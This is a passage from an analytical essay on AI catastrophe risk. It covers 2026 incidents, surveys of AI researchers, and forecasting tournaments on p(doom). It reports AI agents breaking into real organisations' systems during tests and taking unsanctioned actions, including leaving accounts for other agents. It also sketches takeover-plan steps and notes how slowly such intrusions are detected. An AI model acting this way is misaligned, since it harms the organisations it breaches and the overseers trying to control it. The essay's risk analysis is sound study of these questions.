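The chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. The true rate may be lower, which would make the cluster more surprising, but a cluster alone is weak evidence of a common cause.

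AI was indirectly connected with at least one of the outages. Organisations have been hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and a hasty repair can break something else. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such repairs. In that case nobody attacked the agency, and the AI that found the flaws was doing what people wanted.

Investigators can also mistake an attack for an accident. Sanger reported that Stuxnet's makers expected Iran to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence when its centrifuges failed, and an official told him that Iran had dismissed staff. A hostile AI could benefit from the same confusion, which is a reason to investigate outages carefully. But an unexplained outage isn't evidence of a hostile AI merely because a clever one would leave no trace.

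### What people noticed and what they missed

Anthropic's search of its own records best shows how easily people overlook such incidents. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake, but the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had detected anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

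Anthropic had found those cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what its models did. The scan missed some tests that also had internet access. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a fourth break-in that had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

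Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, a far higher rate than four in 481 million transcripts. Most of those transcripts probably came from models with easy tasks or no internet access, whereas AISI gave a very capable model a hard task and open internet access. The AISI rate may overstate how often agents would take such actions independently, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Neither rate measures how often an AI would misbehave in ordinary use.

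These delays support part of the fourth premise, that an AI could act too secretly for people to respond. Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach for weeks, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. The agents mostly weren't trying to hide from the companies running them, which kept complete records they could search later. An AI that copied itself to someone else's computers would leave no such record. Investigators also know only about the incidents they have found, and a more careful AI would be less likely to be caught. But a network intrusion is much easier to overlook than a new factory, so slow detection of intrusions is little evidence that a factory would go unnoticed.

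The incidents are weaker evidence for the third premise, that an AI could obtain physical means. None of the 2026 agents used its access to get money or machinery, or damaged equipment as Stuxnet did. The agents were persistent in Anthropic's sense, but security engineers use "persistence" to mean keeping a foothold in a system after breaking in. The closest any of the agents is known to have come to that is the accounts Mythos 5 left for other agents. Models have sometimes completed AISI's simulated industrial network, but no AI in these incidents had to keep its access to a real system while people were trying to remove it.

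## What surveys and forecasters say

No AI has yet fought people for lasting control of the physical world, so there are no past cases to show how often one would win. Researchers have instead asked people to estimate the danger. The answer is usually a single probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often called p(doom), and rarely includes an explanation of how AI would cause it.

### What AI researchers answered

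Since 2016, AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI venues. It ran its most recent published survey in 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He cites the survey to rebut the suspicion that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. The survey is good evidence against this because most respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

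Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 researchers in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. On the broadest question, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among audience members at a Harvard event who later answered an adapted version of that question. Results depend heavily on who answers, and people who attend such an event are not typical.

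AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to about 20,000 researchers, paying participants and not mentioning risk in the invitation. About 15% replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the surveys, Grace points out that researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is a good reply to the charge that worried researchers inflated the result. But it also means that people who have discussed the subject a few times at most still answer 5%, and they have probably not considered how an AI would get control of factories.

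The wording of the question also affects the answers. Grace and her colleagues randomly gave each researcher one of three versions. One asked about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, and another asked about humans' inability to control AI causing it. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second can't be more likely than the first. Yet the median answer was 5% for the first and 10% for the second. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that questions like these promote the idea they are supposed to measure. Grace replies that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. That shows that few people quit because they objected to the questions, but not that the wording had no effect on those who finished.

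### One number for several outcomes

All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expects everyone to die and one who expects AI to rule over comfortable people can give the same answer. Grace chose this wording to include outcomes that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

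A single estimate of the chance of "doom" can cover very different outcomes. Alexander quotes Paul Christiano as giving a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano broke his estimate down by outcome. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and an 11% chance of a takeover in which most people die.

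Even a question about extinction alone would not isolate the disputed step. If a misaligned superintelligence is the only danger, then

*P*(extinction) = *P*(misaligned superintelligence) × *P*(extinction | misaligned superintelligence).

Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a misaligned superintelligence will exist and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. Another thinks there is only a 5% chance that it will exist, but that it would certainly kill everyone. Both would put the overall risk at 5%, although they disagree about whether intelligence leads to physical power. A survey that reports only the overall risk doesn't show which view its respondents hold.

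AI researchers, like the Anthropic employees who gave warnings in September, are better placed to judge how fast AI will improve than to judge the disputed step from intellect to physical harm. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Their most frequent worries were concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. In an earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field found that many AI experts had had little exposure even to the basic concepts of AI safety.

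### Superforecasters and worried experts

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought them together with experts in a tournament about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Months of discussion hardly changed either figure.

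To find out why, FRI then paid 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI to argue with one another for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. FRI had chosen the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence about opinion in general.

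Both projects also asked about mass deaths short of extinction, which makes it possible to estimate roughly how likely each group thought it was that a disaster on that scale would become total:

| Group | AI causes mass deaths by 2100 | AI causes the worst outcome by 2100 | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Tournament: superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
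| Follow-up: worried participants | 32% | 20% | 63% |
| Follow-up: sceptics | 1% | 0.12% | 12% |

In the tournament, "mass deaths" meant that at least 10% of people died within five years, and in the follow-up it meant more than 60%. The last column is approximate because it is one median divided by another.

In the tournament, the two groups' estimates differed about eightfold on extinction but hardly at all on whether a catastrophe would kill everyone. In the follow-up, the worried participants' estimate for the worst outcome was about 170 times the sceptics'. Disagreement about whether AI would kill most people accounted for a factor of 32, and disagreement about whether the worst outcome would then follow accounted for a factor of only about five. The sceptics thought killing the last survivors would be hard, but they had much greater doubts about whether AI would kill most of humanity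 in the first place.

Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work at about 90% by 2100. That is a lower standard than superintelligence, but it means much of their disagreement was about what would happen after AI became very able. Some sceptics argued that an AI would need advanced physical abilities to gain power over resources, and that the necessary robots were unlikely to exist by 2100. A worried participant replied that people could act on the AI's behalf, willingly or under pressure. By the end of the eight weeks, the two sides had reached much the same positions as the writers who dispute the third premise, that an AI could obtain physical means.

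In the follow-up, FRI defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than AI Impacts had. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for a million years. An AI that permanently ruled billions of living people would not count. One worried participant lowered their estimate partly because they decided that some of the futures they feared were takeovers that did not meet this definition.

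### How hard it is to kill everyone

Some sceptics gave concrete examples of people who might survive. One pointed out that Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people, can be reached only by air or sea. Another noted that about three quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live at subsistence level in the countryside, so more than seven million people would be left even if only they survived. A third sceptic accepted that an AI might think of new ways to cause extinction, but thought carrying them out would matter just as much and depend less on computing power.

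The worried participants answered that a superintelligence would think of methods that people can't. One of them also suggested that an AI could first win enough public support to reshape the world, so that few people lived out of reach and it knew where those few were. The suggestion answers the point about Iqaluit better because it doesn't require an unknown weapon. But as in the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, the AI must already have a great deal of power before the killing starts.

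Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds by 2030. One possibility was an AI-controlled robot assembling a complicated model car from written instructions. Nine of the 11 sceptics said this would not change their estimate at all, although robotics was among their reasons for doubt. Evidence that an AI outside the laboratory could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off would matter more. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance of happening by the end of 2030, compared with 25% for the median worried participant. If it did happen, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe about tenfold, but only to 1%. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have done all three.

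### Which step people reject

Informal polls on Twitter in 2023 addressed the disputed step more directly. Respondents were to assume that a hostile superintelligence was already loose on the internet but could not improve itself or invent anything fundamentally new. They then answered questions about each stage of a simple takeover plan.

Few people doubted that the AI could earn money or hire helpers. The most commonly doubted step was stopping rival superintelligences from appearing, which 48.6% thought would probably fail and 43.7% thought would work. On the plan as a whole, 49.1% thought the AI would probably lose and 34.1% thought it would probably win. About a third thought humans would survive even if the AI already controlled the world and had automated everything it needed.

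Anyone who saw the polls could answer, so the percentages don't represent the public or any group of experts. The answers were also hard to reconcile, since multiplying the chances people gave the separate steps would give the AI much worse odds than they gave it overall. Many of the same people probably rejected one step after another because they didn't accept the premise. Respondents saw capable opponents as a bigger obstacle for the AI than its lack of a body. A proper survey could ask the same questions of logistics experts, soldiers, epidemiologists and factory managers.

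### Guesses and decisions

Published estimates from individuals range from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, has said 10% to 20%. Axios reported that he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Combining many guesses evens out some individual oddities, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with about three percentage points coming from AI.

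Some of these guesses may also depend on how people think about small numbers. In an experiment that Grace discusses, the organisers gave one group the odds of some rare events, including death by lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace regards this as a single surprising result and doubts that someone who means one in a million would write 5%.

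Grace's main defence of the surveys is that governments have to guess anyway. Deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology means guessing how much good and harm it will do, and she would rather governments relied on the open guesses of many informed people than on the hidden guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a good reason to ask for estimates, but not to treat 5% as a measurement, and Grace herself says that the forecasts are rough and often need more careful analysis.

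The exact probability of disaster may not matter much for policy. One of FRI's sceptics thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. Even 0.12% of 8.3 billion people is about ten million expected deaths. But a government deciding whether to limit robot factories or keep AI out of military command needs to know which route to disaster is most likely, which a single p(doom) doesn't show.

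### Good and bad records

Sceptics have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

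Superforecasters' errors about AI scores on mathematics tests give some reason to doubt their low estimates of extinction risk. Some sceptics gave low figures partly because they thought 2100 was too soon for dangerous AI, and one said that his view would be substantially different for the following centuries. If AI is arriving decades earlier than they expected, their estimates for this century should rise. But a forecaster who was badly wrong about mathematics tests can still be right about how hard it is to reach everyone in Papua New Guinea, and experts who predicted the scores correctly have not shown any special knowledge of armies or supply chains.

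Superforecasters have since become less cautious about software. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years sooner than the median expert, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This forecast is consistent with thinking that an AI would struggle to obtain physical means.

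AI researchers' answers suggest that their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are only loosely connected. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Their median answer to the broadest question about extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%.

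Forecasts of test scores can be checked within months, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. They get almost no such feedback on forecasts of extinction. FRI's sceptics gave a 99.88% chance that the world would reach 2100 without an existential catastrophe, and the worried participants gave an 80% chance. If the world does, the result would favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.25 (0.9988/0.80). If a catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.
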